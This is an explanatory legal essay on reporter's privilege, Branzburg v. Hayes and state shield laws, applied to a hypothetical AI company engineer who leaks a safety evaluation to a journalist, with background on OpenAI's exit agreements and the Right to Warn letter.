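# Shield laws, Branzburg v. Hayes and AI company employees who take safety concerns to journalists

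## Who can be made to name a source, and what AI company staff have signed

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right, where a court recognises one, to refuse to reveal sources or unpublished material. In the United States it comes mostly from the states. More than 40 have a shield law, a statute or constitutional clause that grants the privilege, and courts in most of the others have created something similar. Freedom Forum, a foundation that promotes the First Amendment, says in its explainer *Reporter's Privilege* that every state except Wyoming had some form of the privilege as of 2024, as did Washington, D.C. Congress has never passed a federal shield law, and in Branzburg v. Hayes (1972) the Supreme Court refused to recognise a First Amendment privilege for reporters called to testify before a grand jury.

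The best-known disputes over the privilege concern crime reporting and government leaks. The same rules now matter to AI company employees. Some of them know things about a system's safety that the public does not, and some tell a journalist. Below, a source is a current or former AI company employee who gives information to a journalist, and a confidential source is one the journalist has promised not to name.

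In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company in California confidentially gives a reporter at a New York newspaper an internal evaluation showing that a launch went ahead over the safety team's objection. The newspaper runs the story, and the company wants to know who the source is.

The engineer faces three dangers. A court may compel the reporter to name the engineer. The company may work out the name itself, from its computer logs or a detail in the story. Once the company has the name, it may fire the engineer, sue, or try to take money from the engineer. A shield law addresses only the first danger. It doesn't stop an employer from reading its own logs or limit what the employer does with the name.

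The privilege also belongs to the reporter, so the engineer can't invoke it and has to rely on the newspaper to do so. Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press*, a guide for employees who are thinking of speaking out, advises them to ask in advance whether the outlet would fight a subpoena in court or hand over a source's name. Some outlets will pay fines, and some of their journalists will go to jail, before they give up a source. Others can't afford a court fight or see no need for one.

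### Subpoenas, contempt and the strength of the privilege

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. A reporter might receive one in a criminal investigation or a private lawsuit, and the difference matters a lot for AI companies.

In criminal investigations, the order to name a source often comes from a grand jury, a body of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. Prosecutors run these proceedings. A company can complain to a prosecutor, but it can't summon a grand jury itself. It can, however, file a civil suit. In the discovery stage of the suit, each side may demand documents and testimony from the other and, by subpoena, from outsiders such as a newspaper. A company that doesn't know who leaked can often sue an unnamed defendant and use discovery to identify that person.

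A reporter who loses a challenge to a subpoena and still refuses to comply risks being held in contempt of court and fined or jailed. Freedom Forum lists several such cases. Vanessa Leggett, who was writing a book about a murder in Houston, spent 168 days in jail from 2001. Judith Miller of the New York Times served 85 days in 2005 for refusing to say who had told her that Valerie Plame worked undercover for the CIA, a fact Miller never published. Josh Wolf, a freelance videographer, served 226 days over footage of a San Francisco protest. In 2008 a federal judge ordered Toni Locy of USA Today to pay, from her own pocket, $500 a day for the first week of refusal, $1,000 a day for the second and $5,000 a day for the third, though the contempt finding did not stand. These were federal matters, where no shield law applies, so they show the severe end of what can happen and are a poor guide to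 what a state court would do.

The strength of the privilege depends on whether it is absolute or qualified. An absolute privilege holds no matter what the other side shows. A qualified one gives way if the other side shows enough need, which usually means passing a three-part test: the information must be relevant to a crime or a clear violation of law, it must be essential to the outcome of the case, and the party demanding it must have tried every other way of getting it. The last requirement, called exhaustion, protects the reporter much more than the employee who was the source, because the obvious other places to look are the company's own staff and systems. A company that wants to satisfy a judge on this point has a reason to question its employees and search its logs first, and it may find the source that way without needing the reporter.

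### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

Like sources in most industries, AI company staff worry about losing their jobs. Their contracts and the form of their pay give them even more to lose if they are identified.

The basic contract is a confidentiality agreement, which employees typically sign when they join. It forbids them to disclose the company's non-public information, even after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone bound only by confidentiality may call a launch reckless but may not hand over the evaluation that shows why. Someone also bound by a non-disparagement clause may not criticize the launch either.

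The leading AI companies also pay a large part of their compensation in shares or similar units, which employees of a private company can't sell on an exchange. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that staff often depend on tender offers, organised sales whose timing and terms the company controls. That gives the company leverage over people who have already earned their shares, including people who have left. Andrew Ho, a researcher who quit OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Fortune that he held about $700,000 in shares he could not legally sell until after the company's stock market listing and the lockup period that follows it. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, quotes Ho calling the stake a "huge proportion" of his net worth. Nobody had threatened Ho, and his complaint was that AI companies are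 overvalued, but a former employee in his position has plenty of reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked there for two years on governance and safety, mostly forecasting, resigned that April because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He refused to sign the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the equity he had given up by refusing came to about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies. The usual figure, "nearly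 $2 million", is an estimate because the shares had no open market price.

Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned through time worked. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The practice seems to go back to 2017, and the ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain how it stayed hidden so long.

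OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clawback terms. Vox's second story, citing unnamed former employees and leaked company documents, then reported that senior leaders including Altman had signed off on the terms. Without these confidential sources, the public would have had only Kokotajlo's account and the company's reply.

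On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also reported that the company would drop the non-disparagement clause from future exit paperwork and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

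All of this was voluntary. No court ruled on the agreements, and no new rule stopped another company from drafting the same terms. The confidentiality agreements also did not change. Kokotajlo, who gave up a great deal to stay free to criticise OpenAI, said at the time that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined.

### The Right to Warn letter and what changed

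On 4 June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two with ties to Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevent them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower law concentrates on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

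The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism through vested pay
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected
- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

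The last of these comes closest to protecting our engineer, but the signatories claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while no adequate anonymous process existed. They accepted that staff should use such a process first once there is one.

That day, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling the company reckless without offering many details. The complaint is fair from a reader's point of view, but the lack of detail is roughly what one would expect from people whose confidentiality agreements were still in force. It also suggests why a reporter would want the document itself.

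The four requests have had mixed results. OpenAI had met most of the first before the letter appeared, and Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements that summer and said it would not enforce the old ones. On anonymity, OpenAI pointed to its Integrity Line, a hotline it had opened in April 2024, but its own compliance team manages the line, and the signatories wanted an independent channel. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted reports to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked Altman for the revised contracts and for the number of times employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). It is not publicly known whether the regulator acted.

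In October 2024 OpenAI became the first of the leading AI companies to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. In the current version, dated January 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns internally in good faith, or who report to an outside authority such as a regulator, the police or Congress. That list does not include newspapers, and the company's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks". The policy mentions possible legal protection for disclosure to the media only in an appendix for the European Union, which does not apply to an engineer in California. The appendix limits that protection to certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

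When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, which are reports that a whistleblower statute forbids an employer to punish. People could dispute whether an embarrassing safety evaluation is a trade secret, but it would be much harder to dispute that it is confidential.

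Other companies' terms are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on whether they have said publicly that their agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. In the January 2026 edition that AIWI describes, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta and xAI each scored 0. These grades reflect public statements more than contracts, and a company's support for whistleblowing may not extend to talking to journalists.

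In a post quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". Firing employees is easier for the company than suing them, because most OpenAI staff work at will and can be dismissed without a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that a dismissed employee could lose lucrative future payouts. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

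If the engineer's employer has terms like OpenAI's, the 2024 reforms help only a little. The engineer can criticise the launch after leaving and keep vested equity. But giving the evaluation to the reporter still breaches the confidentiality agreement, and the engineer could lose the job and any unvested equity. The reporter knows who the source is but the company doesn't, so it can't act against the engineer yet.

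## Branzburg v. Hayes and the case for making reporters testify

If a grand jury wanted the engineer's name from the reporter, the reporter's First Amendment rights would depend on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 5–4 in June 1972. The Court has not ruled on the question since. Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that a reporter has to answer a grand jury's relevant questions like anyone else, even when the answer breaks a promise to a source.

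### The three reporters

Paul Branzburg worked for the Courier-Journal in Louisville, Kentucky. In November 1969 he wrote about watching two young people make hashish from marijuana, a business they said had earned them about $5,000 in three weeks. He had promised not to name them, and he refused to do so when a county grand jury asked who they were. For a 1971 story about drug use in Frankfort, the state capital, he interviewed several dozen users and saw some of them smoke marijuana. A second Kentucky grand jury summoned him over that story.

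Kentucky already had a broadly worded shield law. Nobody could compel a journalist to disclose "the source of any information" that he had obtained and his newspaper had published, and the statute expressly covered grand juries. Kentucky's highest court read the word "source" narrowly. It held that a reporter could refuse to identify an informant who had supplied information, but had to testify about events he had seen himself, including who took part in them. The hashish makers were Branzburg's informants, but he had also watched them commit a felony, so the statute did not protect him. A shield law can therefore leave a reporter unprotected if the court regards him as an eyewitness, and the same problem arises whenever the leak itself is the suspected crime.

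Paul Pappas, a television newsman and photographer, went to New Bedford, Massachusetts, in July 1970 to cover civil disorders. The Black Panthers, a militant Black political party, let him into their boarded-up headquarters on condition that he disclose nothing he saw or heard inside except an expected police raid. He stayed about three hours, but no raid came and he did not report a story. Two months later he told a grand jury what he had seen outside the building but not what had happened inside. Massachusetts had no shield law, and its highest court ruled that he had to testify.

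Earl Caldwell covered the Black Panthers for the New York Times, and they trusted him enough to give him interviews that other reporters could not get. A federal grand jury in California was investigating threats against President Nixon, among other possible crimes. It first demanded Caldwell's notes and tapes, and later only his testimony. The trial judge ruled that Caldwell had to appear but could withhold confidential information unless the government showed a compelling national interest that it could serve in no other way. Caldwell refused to enter the room. He believed that, because the hearing was secret, the Panthers would see even his appearance as a possible betrayal. The judge held him in contempt, and the federal appeals court reversed that decision. The Supreme Court ruled against Caldwell and the other two reporters.

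### White's argument

The reporters had asked for only limited protection, and White rejected it. They wanted to be excused from appearing or testifying unless the government first showed that they had information relevant to a crime, that the information was not available elsewhere, and that the need for it outweighed the harm to newsgathering.

White started from the duty that everyone else has to answer a grand jury's questions, even about a crime they learned of in confidence from a friend. General laws on wages, labour relations, competition and taxes apply to newspapers as they do to other businesses, even if they make news harder to gather. White pointed out that the government had not censored anybody or forbidden reporters to use confidential sources. It wanted reporters to answer questions that it could put to any other witness.

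White thought a grand jury had an especially good claim to reporters' testimony. It protects people from unfounded charges as well as bringing charges, so missing testimony can harm the innocent as well as help the guilty. He saw no sense in requiring prosecutors to prove that a crime had occurred, or that nobody else had the information, before the grand jury could hear a reporter, because finding those things out is the grand jury's job.

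The reporters' main argument was that sources would stop talking. White accepted that some would, but he found the evidence thin. In a survey of 975 reporters by the law professor Vince Blasi, slightly more than half said they relied on regular confidential sources for at least 10% of their stories. Of that group, only 8% could say with some certainty that the threat of subpoenas had hurt their work, and 11% were unsure. Another study asked newspaper editors how many stories a year they based on information received in confidence. The Tucson Daily Citizen, with a circulation of about 42,000, answered "virtually innumerable", while the Cleveland Plain Dealer, with almost nine times the circulation, answered "rarely". White added that the American press had flourished without a constitutional privilege, and that nobody had claimed one in court until 1958.

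The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because reporters can't count the people who never called. Blasi also conducted it before the ruling, so it couldn't show how sources would act once they knew that a grand jury could make a reporter name them. Justice Potter Stewart, in dissent, replied that the Court had never demanded such proof in other First Amendment cases. When the Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, it reasoned that exposure would probably drive members away, without asking how many would leave.

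White's other practical objection is harder to answer. If the risk of a subpoena is enough to silence a source, a privilege that a judge may later set aside won't reassure that source much. White described two cases in which judges had considered a journalist's claim to protection and still ordered testimony, one of them over the 1970 bombing of a University of Wisconsin building. He concluded that only an absolute privilege would satisfy such sources, and the reporters had not asked for one. The engineer would have the same problem with any qualified privilege, because the engineer has to decide whether to talk long before a judge rules on it.

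Courts would also have to decide who counts as a journalist. White wrote that freedom of the press belongs as much to the "lonely pamphleteer" with a mimeograph machine as to a large publisher, and that lecturers, pollsters, novelists and academics inform the public too. He worried that criminals might set up a newspaper to avoid grand jury questioning, and that judges could not deny it the privilege without examining its content. Judges would also have to decide which crimes were important enough to require a reporter's testimony, although legislatures had outlawed them all.

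The decision left Congress and the states free to create a privilege as broad or as narrow as they liked, and 17 states already had a shield statute. State courts could find a privilege in their states' constitutions. White also pointed to guidelines the Justice Department had adopted in 1970, under which prosecutors were supposed to try other sources and get the Attorney General's approval before subpoenaing a journalist. He thought the guidelines might resolve most disputes, though the department could change them.

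### Sources who break the law

White treated sources differently according to their part in the crime. Some, like the hashish makers, are committing it and want anonymity to escape prosecution, a wish White called "hardly deserving of constitutional protection". He also noted that stealing documents or tapping a telephone may well produce news, but the First Amendment does not excuse either act. In his view, it also does not protect a reporter's agreement to conceal who did it.

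Other sources have done nothing illegal but know about someone else's crime. White recognised that they might fear for their jobs or safety, and that an unknown number would stay silent if a reporter might have to identify them. He still thought it more important to prosecute crimes that sources had already described than to preserve future stories about crime from people nobody could check. He also wrote that such a source could go to the authorities, who have experience in protecting informants. That option is less helpful to AI company staff because, as the Right to Warn signatories knew, a prosecutor can do little with a tip about a launch that broke no law.

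White also objected that an impenetrable constitutional shield would equally protect well-meaning informants and people who "for pay or otherwise betray their trust to their employer or associates". The engineer could be both. But White's harshest passages are about criminals, and breaking a promise to an employer is not by itself a crime. Whether those passages apply to the engineer would depend on how the engineer obtained the evaluation and what was in it.

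### Powell's vote and Stewart's test

White needed Justice Lewis Powell's vote for a majority. Powell joined White's opinion but also wrote a short concurrence to stress "the limited nature" of the holding. He wrote that a reporter could still ask a judge for protection if the questions had only a remote connection to the investigation, or if they would expose a confidential source "without a legitimate need of law enforcement". The judge would then decide on the facts of each case, balancing press freedom against the duty to testify. Powell said in a footnote that the reporter would have to appear first. He rejected Stewart's approach because he thought it placed burdens on the government too heavy to allow a fair balancing.

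Stewart, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, would have required the government to meet three conditions before a reporter had to reveal a confidence to a grand jury:

- probable cause to believe that the reporter has information clearly relevant to a specific probable violation of law
- proof that the government cannot get the information by means less damaging to First Amendment rights
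- a compelling and overriding interest in the information

This is close to the three-part test that courts now use for a qualified privilege. Stewart reasoned that the public needs news, that reporters need informants to find it, and that some informants will speak only in confidence. He said explicitly that the privilege exists to get information to the public, and that the informant's personal concerns do not count for their own sake. So even under the most influential argument for the privilege, its purpose is not to protect the engineer's job.

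The fourth dissenter, Justice William Douglas, thought a reporter not involved in a crime did not have to appear before a grand jury. He found it "amazing" that the New York Times had asked only for a balancing test.

Lawyers disagree about how to read these votes. On one view, Powell joined White's opinion in full, so it is the opinion of the Court and a concurrence can't narrow it. On another, the ruling goes no further than Powell was willing to go, because White needed his vote. Powell and the four dissenters, who wanted at least as much protection as he did, then form a majority of five for some kind of balancing. One can also avoid the problem by confining the decision to grand juries and treating other proceedings as open. Tatel, in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Miller*, a later federal appeals case about a leak, wrote that Powell's case-by-case approach fits "uncomfortably, to say the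 least" with White's categorical rejection of the reporters' claims.

Powell's concurrence has mattered much more outside grand jury proceedings than in them. He voted against all three reporters, including Caldwell, who had persuaded an appeals court that he did not have to appear at all. If the questions are relevant and the investigation is genuine, a reporter is likely to lose under Powell's view as well as White's.

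### The federal appeals courts today

The Congressional Research Service published the most recent survey, *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources*, in August 2026. Most federal appeals courts recognise some form of qualified First Amendment privilege. The briefing names the Second, Third, Fourth, Fifth, Ninth, Tenth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits. At least one circuit takes the minority view that Branzburg rules out any First Amendment privilege.

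Some circuits that recognise the privilege apply it only in civil suits, while others apply it in criminal matters too. It generally covers the identity of a confidential source, and some courts extend it to other confidential material. Some have also let book authors, academics and newsletter writers use it, which suggests that judges can cope with the difficulty of defining who qualifies, which troubled White. When deciding whether to order disclosure, courts typically weigh the press's need to protect its sources against the relevance of the information, the strength of the government's interest and whether there are less intrusive ways to get the information.

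The differences between circuits almost disappear when a reporter is called before a grand jury. The Congressional Research Service found no circuit that appears to recognise the privilege in that setting, at least unless the subpoena was issued in bad faith. Reporters in New York and California can therefore expect much the same treatment before a federal grand jury, even though both states have shield laws.

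### When the leak is the crime

In most investigations, the usual need test gives a reporter some protection. To find Branzburg's hashish makers, the police could have sent in an undercover officer, and a judge could have told them to try that first. In a leak investigation, however, the suspected crime is giving the information to the reporter, so the source's identity is plainly relevant and essential. The only other person certain to know it is the source, who has a constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Prosecutors can search logs and question colleagues, but if these fail, they meet the test almost automatically.

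Two appeals courts faced this problem in quick succession, both in cases involving Judith Miller. One was the Plame case, *In re Grand Jury Subpoena, Miller*, over which she went to jail. The D.C. Circuit first issued its decision in February 2005 and reissued it in 2006. A grand jury wanted to know which officials had told Miller and Matthew Cooper of Time magazine about Plame's work for the CIA. Both refused to say, and a district judge held them in contempt. The three appeals judges unanimously upheld the order, agreeing that Branzburg ruled out a First Amendment defence.

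They disagreed about whether federal common law, which judges develop case by case, could give reporters a privilege instead. In 1975 Congress had authorised federal courts to develop privileges "in the light of reason and experience", and the Supreme Court had since used that power to protect what patients tell their psychotherapists. According to a later D.C. Circuit summary, Judge David Sentelle would have held that reporters had no such privilege, Judge Karen Henderson thought the court need not decide, and Judge David Tatel would have recognised one.

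The other case was the Second Circuit's *The New York Times Company v. Alberto Gonzales* (2006). In December 2001 Miller and her colleague Philip Shenon learned that the government was about to act against two Islamic charities it suspected of funding terrorism. Each reporter called one of the charities for comment the day before federal agents searched it. The government said the calls had tipped off the targets and put agents at risk. To find the leaker, it threatened to get the reporters' phone records from their phone companies, which would not promise to warn the newspaper first. The Times sued, and a district judge ruled in its favour.

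The appeals court reversed by two votes to one. It held, in the press's favor, that whatever privilege protects a reporter also protects the reporter's phone records when a telephone company holds them. But the majority also held that any common-law privilege would give way on these facts and that Branzburg ruled out a constitutional one. Judge Ralph Winter wrote that the grand jury could not make an informed decision to go further "without the reporters' evidence", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2006), a group that gives journalists legal help.

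The majority limited its ruling to leaks that reach the targets of upcoming searches and asset freezes. The New York Sun's *Court Hands New York Times a Setback in Miller Case* quoted Winter's reassurance that courts can easily find ways to protect reporters and their sources when the reporters uncover government corruption or the misuse of investigative powers. It is unclear whether a court would show the same concern for reporting on a private company's safety failures.

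### Tatel's and Sack's answers

Tatel and Robert Sack, the dissenting judge in the Second Circuit, both concluded that a leak case needs an extra step. Tatel observed that leaks will usually be "extremely difficult to prove without the reporter's aid", so he would have weighed the harm the leak caused against the leaked information's value as news. The reporters offered no empirical proof of the likely effect on sources, but Tatel pointed out that the Supreme Court had not required such proof for psychotherapists either. He relied instead on the fact that 49 states and the District of Columbia already protected reporters' sources in some form.

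Tatel's test did not protect Miller and Cooper. Salon (2005) reported that he thought Plame's job had little news value and that exposing it had done serious harm. He would have protected the source if the leak had been "either less harmful or more newsworthy". Henderson doubted that weighing harm and news value was useful or appropriate. She noted that neither her own court, in civil cases, nor the Justice Department considered these factors. She was not convinced that a judge should ask more than whether the evidence was essential and whether prosecutors had tried other ways to get it.

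Sack would have kept those two requirements and added a third. According to the Congressional Research Service, he wanted the government to show that keeping the source secret would be "contrary to the public interest", taking into account the interest in both disclosure and a free flow of news. He wrote that without this requirement, the usual test "typically" strikes "no balance at all" in a leak case. Sack agreed with much of the majority's opinion, but he questioned whether prosecutors needed the phone records and whether they had done enough to trace the leak before demanding them.

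The engineer would have a good argument under either judge's approach. An evaluation showing that a launch went ahead over the safety team's objection has obvious public value, and publishing it would mainly harm the company's business. A document explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would be a much harder case, even if the source's motive was the same. But the source would have to guess how a judge would weigh the public value against the harm, which is White's objection to a qualified privilege. Neither approach is law, because Tatel wrote only for himself and Sack was outvoted.

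### The subpoenas of 2025 and 2026

For a long time prosecutors rarely tried to make reporters testify, partly because of the guidelines White had praised. In 2025 and 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed several journalists to testify before grand juries about their sources for national security stories. Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters' grand jury testimony, sources say*, reported for the Associated Press in June that the department had dropped subpoenas to Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post and to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said that in leak investigations "reporters are not our targets", but that the department would keep investigating officials who gave them secrets. Prosecutors may be unable to make a case against those officials without a reporter's testimony,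 even when the reporter isn't a target.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the department withdrew the subpoenas in June and July 2026, after the news organisations had challenged them. The challenges may have prompted the withdrawals, but Durkin Richer and Tucker found that the department's reasons were unclear. Either way, withdrawing a subpoena sets no precedent that would block future ones.

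The department has not dropped its subpoena to Matthew Cole, a freelance journalist. In September 2025, he and Dave Philipps reported in the New York Times that a secret Navy SEAL mission to plant a listening device in North Korea in 2019 had gone wrong and that unarmed North Koreans had died. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Freelance reporter subpoenaed for testimony, notes in leak investigation* dates the subpoena to 9 February 2026. FBI agents tried to serve it at Cole's home in New York before it went to his lawyer. Reuters' *US Justice Department subpoenas New York Times freelancer over North Korea story* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Virginia want his testimony and more than two years of his notes. They had already sought his phone records from AT&T in November 2025, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*.

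Cole asked the federal court in eastern Virginia to quash, or cancel, the subpoena. A magistrate judge recommended that the court refuse, and Cole objected. On 17 November 2026 the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press filed a brief supporting him, which it describes in *Court should quash subpoena issued to New York Times freelancer* (2026). The group argues that the subpoena is far too broad, because it covers two years of reporting and about two dozen confidential sources. It also argues that the Espionage Act, the law behind the investigation, is unconstitutionally vague when prosecutors apply it to journalists' sources. The district court had not ruled when the group filed.

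The argument about breadth is probably more promising. Even White expected judges to supervise grand juries, and Powell's concurrence gives Cole a basis for objecting to questions about sources who had nothing to do with the SEAL story. The argument would offer less protection to whoever described the mission to him, because the grand jury is trying to identify that person.

Cole also has the New York Times paying for his defence. "Independent journalists have few resources to fight the government," he wrote. An AI company employee who gives a document to a freelancer or a newsletter writer can't count on that journalist having a publisher to cover the legal fees.

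### What prosecutors would have to allege against an AI company's source

The subpoenas of 2025 and 2026 concerned government secrets, whereas an AI company's safety evaluation is usually a private document. Breaching a confidentiality agreement gives the company a reason to sue or dismiss the engineer, but it is not in itself a crime. Grand juries investigate crimes, so a leak like the engineer's would reach one only if prosecutors suspected an offence.

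The most obvious possible offence is theft of trade secrets, which can be a federal crime. Prosecutors might also suspect that the engineer stole documents or accessed files without authorisation. If the company did classified work, they could consider the Espionage Act. In Gonzales, the Second Circuit cited the Act's ban on giving national defence information to people not entitled to receive it, and added that leaking a planned search could amount to obstruction of justice. These offences would be much harder to apply to an engineer who described an internal safety dispute from memory, without revealing anything technical or classified, than to one who copied a confidential file.

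The engineer might also be useful as a witness to someone else's crime. If the evaluation suggested that the company had defrauded its customers, a grand jury investigating the company might want to question the engineer who leaked it, and under Branzburg it could ask the reporter for the engineer's name. Prosecutors would have much less need for the reporter's testimony than in a leak investigation, because they could subpoena the evaluation from the company and ask who had worked on it. A court applying Stewart's test would probably make them do so before turning to the reporter, which White's opinion does not require.

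Prosecutors would not have to prove any of this in advance. White wrote that a grand jury may begin with a tip or a rumour and need not establish that a crime has occurred before it calls a reporter. A company's complaint that someone had stolen its trade secrets could be enough to start an investigation, if a prosecutor was willing to take it up. Both White and Powell said that courts should not tolerate bad faith, so the reporter could object that the investigation was a pretext for helping the company find its leaker. But grand juries work in secret, and a reporter would rarely have evidence to prove the pretext.

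The reporter's protection would then depend largely on whether the grand jury was federal or state. In a federal investigation, the reporter could do little except try to show bad faith or irrelevance. In a state investigation of the same leak, the reporter could also invoke any protection the state had created, as White's opinion left states free to do.

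## State shield laws: what they protect and for whom

In a state court, the engineer's anonymity depends more on the wording of the state's shield law than on Branzburg. Some of these laws would let the reporter refuse to name the engineer no matter what the company showed, some leave the decision to a judge, and some may not cover the person the engineer talked to.

### The argument for protecting a reporter's silence

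The usual argument for a shield law is the one Stewart made in Branzburg, that some sources will speak only in confidence. A promise of anonymity gives a source little protection if a court can make the reporter break it. White replied that the press had flourished without a constitutional privilege.

Koningisor challenges that reply in *The De Facto Reporter's Privilege*. Then a First Amendment fellow at the New York Times, she searched old newspapers, autobiographies and unpublished cases, and concluded that American judges, legislators and prosecutors had long protected reporters informally. Some judges ruled that a reporter's testimony was not material, and others punished a refusal to testify lightly or not at all. According to a 1932 newspaper report, one judge sentenced a reporter to as much as thirty days in jail but released him after five because of "an avalanche of protest". If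 she is right, the press flourished with an informal privilege, and we can't infer from its history how sources would behave without one.

The direct evidence is mixed. Koningisor cites surveys in which reporters said well-known subpoena fights had made sources more fearful, but also a 1985 study in which most respondents did not seem to have changed their behaviour after a decade of court rulings.

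Arizona's courts have given a different reason for protecting journalists, one that suits a corporate leak better. Besides its shield law, Arizona has a Media Subpoena Law, which requires anyone who subpoenas a journalist to swear that they have already tried every other source. *Shield law statute*, a state-by-state guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes an Arizona appeals court as saying that journalists should not have to serve as "surrogate investigators for private litigants". This argument doesn't depend on how sources behave. An AI company can use its own staff and lawyers to find out who leaked an evaluation, so it is reasonable to ask why a newspaper should do that work.

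Subpoenas also cost news outlets money even when they fail. *Support for HB158* (2025), a letter to Idaho legislators from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a subpoena to BoiseDev, a local news site, for its communications with a source. The other side eventually withdrew it, but BoiseDev had already spent thousands of dollars on lawyers. A clear statute should shorten these disputes, which matters most to the small outlets that can least afford to protect a source.

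Most of the stories that press groups cite in support of the privilege exposed governments. Freedom Forum's closest example to a corporate leak is a 2004 Houston Chronicle investigation, based on a confidential source, into a hospital that had abused its tax-exempt status. The hospital paid a $1 million fine and its trustees resigned. But a shield law applies equally to a source who sends a reporter real trade secrets out of spite. In that case the company has been wronged, and the law may keep it from questioning the best witness.

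### How many states have a shield law

As of July 2026, 41 states and Washington, D.C. had a shield statute, according to a Reporters Committee count repeated in the New England First Amendment Coalition's *Massachusetts Senate Approves Journalist Shield Protections for First Time*. The often-quoted figure of 49 also includes states where only court decisions protect reporters. Some publications confuse the two figures. Justia's *Reporter Shield Laws*, for example, says all but one state has passed a statute.

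Other counts are out of date. In *Journalists' Privilege to Withhold Information in Judicial and Other Proceedings*, an earlier report, the Congressional Research Service found 33 states with a shield statute. Hawaii lost its law in 2013 and got a new one in June 2023, when the governor signed the bill (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to Evidence*, 2023). Idaho's law took effect on 1 July 2025 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2025).

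Massachusetts is the most prominent of the nine states without a statute. In July 2026 its Senate voted unanimously to add one to a public records bill. Under the amendment, a court could order a journalist to name a confidential source only if clear and convincing evidence showed, among other things, that the information was unavailable elsewhere and that an overriding public interest required disclosure. The House version had no such provision, so a conference committee had to settle the difference. Without a statute, Massachusetts judges weigh each case separately, and NEFAC notes that the state's highest court has never recognised a reporter's privilege, so even the figure of 49 may be too high.

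### Who counts as a journalist

Freedom Forum distinguishes between status-based and functional definitions of a journalist. A status-based definition depends on whom the person works for, and usually requires a regular job or a formal contract with a news outlet. A functional definition depends on whether the person was gathering information in order to publish it. Legislators often choose a status-based definition so that nobody can escape a subpoena by starting a blog. White had the same worry about criminals who set up a newspaper.

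Newspaper reporters qualify under either definition. California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1070*, covers publishers, editors, reporters and anyone else "connected with" a periodical or working for one. "Connected with" probably includes a freelancer on assignment.

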